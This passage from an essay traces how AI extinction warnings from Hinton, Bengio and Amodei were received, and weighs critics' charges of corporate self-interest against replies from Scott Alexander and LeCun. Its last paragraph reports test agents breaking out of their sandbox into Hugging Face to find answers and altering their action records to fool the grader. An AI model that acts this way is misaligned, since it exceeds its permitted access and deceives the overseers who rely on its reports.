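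It is also hard to separate the effect of what the models could do from the effect of how many people used them, because ChatGPT was both more capable and more popular than GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. About six years after his first comment on Bengio, Krueger wrote that GPT-3 had helped to change researchers' views "somewhat". This suggests that capability had some effect without mass use, but it is one person's impression.

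Hinton's eminence alone probably did not make his warning front-page news, since he had already told The New Yorker in 2015 that he doubted people could control AI. However, he made that remark in passing, was talking about the 2070s, and had not yet won the Turing Award. A public warning from a well-known practitioner was not enough either, because Russell had been giving one under his own name since 2014. A columnist noted in *Canadian artificial intelligence leader Geoffrey Hinton piles on fears of computer takeover* that people who had warned earlier seemed "a little miffed" by the coverage of a late convert, while others thought his authority made a difference. It may have, but he also spoke when millions of people had just tried a chatbot for themselves.

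Musk called Hinton to agree with him, according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*. Musk thought machines would keep people around out of curiosity, which seemed to Hinton "a pretty thin thread for existence to hang on".

### From ignorance to self-interest

Once Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories had signed the statement, critics could hardly say that nobody who built AI was worried. Hinton has continued to give the warning, and in September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026)). But by then the most prominent warnings came from people who sold AI, and many critics questioned their motives instead of their knowledge.

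Amodei published an essay that month called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was improving faster than people could make it safe, and proposed independent evaluators inside each laboratory, followed by agreements among companies and then among countries to control the pace. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed and that Musk, the best-known outsider in 2015 but now the head of an AI company, wrote "Dario is right". The head of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax".

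In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei proposed a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) responded the next day, telling readers "you are not cynical enough". It noted that Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and argued that the proposed regulation would depend on institutions tied to the company, its founders and its investors.

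The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* had made a more careful version of this case in October. Complicated rules cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, so they discourage new competitors. Racing is also expensive, and if the leading companies agree to slow down, each can spend less on training without fear of being overtaken. The article conceded that Amodei might have "some benevolent intentions". This is a better argument than the theory that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, because it explains why a company might want everyone, including itself, to slow down.

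Scott Alexander (2026), who had listed worried researchers in 2015, answered the new charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argued that researchers outside the big companies were just as concerned as those inside. He cited Hinton, Bengio and a 2024 survey in which over half of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similar. He also named people who had left AI companies to warn of the risk, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI.

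Alexander's best evidence about Amodei is a 62-page record of a discussion on 27 October 2013, in which Amodei was already debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He did not work in the technology industry at the time. In a 2017 podcast, when he worked at OpenAI, he said he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate on safety. Anthropic did not exist yet, so protecting it can't have been his motive.

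Alexander overstated his case when he wrote that the stories about corporate motives were all "clearly false". He said that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked half-time at Google for ten years and had only just left. More importantly, evidence that Amodei is sincere does not refute the charge that his rules would favour Anthropic, because a person can honestly fear a disaster and still write rules that suit his company, perhaps without noticing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern was genuine, but still objected to letting the industry police itself.

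That objection is about who should write the rules, and it would be just as serious if the danger were real. The charge of ignorance, if true, would have been a reason to doubt the danger. The charge of self-interest is a weaker reason, because people can profit from a true warning as well as a false one.

LeCun still rejects the warning altogether. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that LeCun called Amodei "deluded". This is closer to the old charge than to the new one of self-interest, since a deluded person means what he says, but Amodei heads a leading AI company. Critics could charge LeCun with self-interest too, because he has a new company, AMI Labs.

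LeCun also had an explanation for the incident that had helped to prompt Amodei's first essay. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a group of AI agents on their ability to exploit software flaws. The agents broke into another company's platform, Hugging Face, where they expected to find some of the answers, and then altered the records of their actions to fool the program grading them. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to keep such programs away from other computers. He may be right about how the agents got out, and a better sandbox might have stopped them. But it would not have changed their aim of getting a good score by any route they could find, which is much as Wiener had expected of a machine that plays to win on points.
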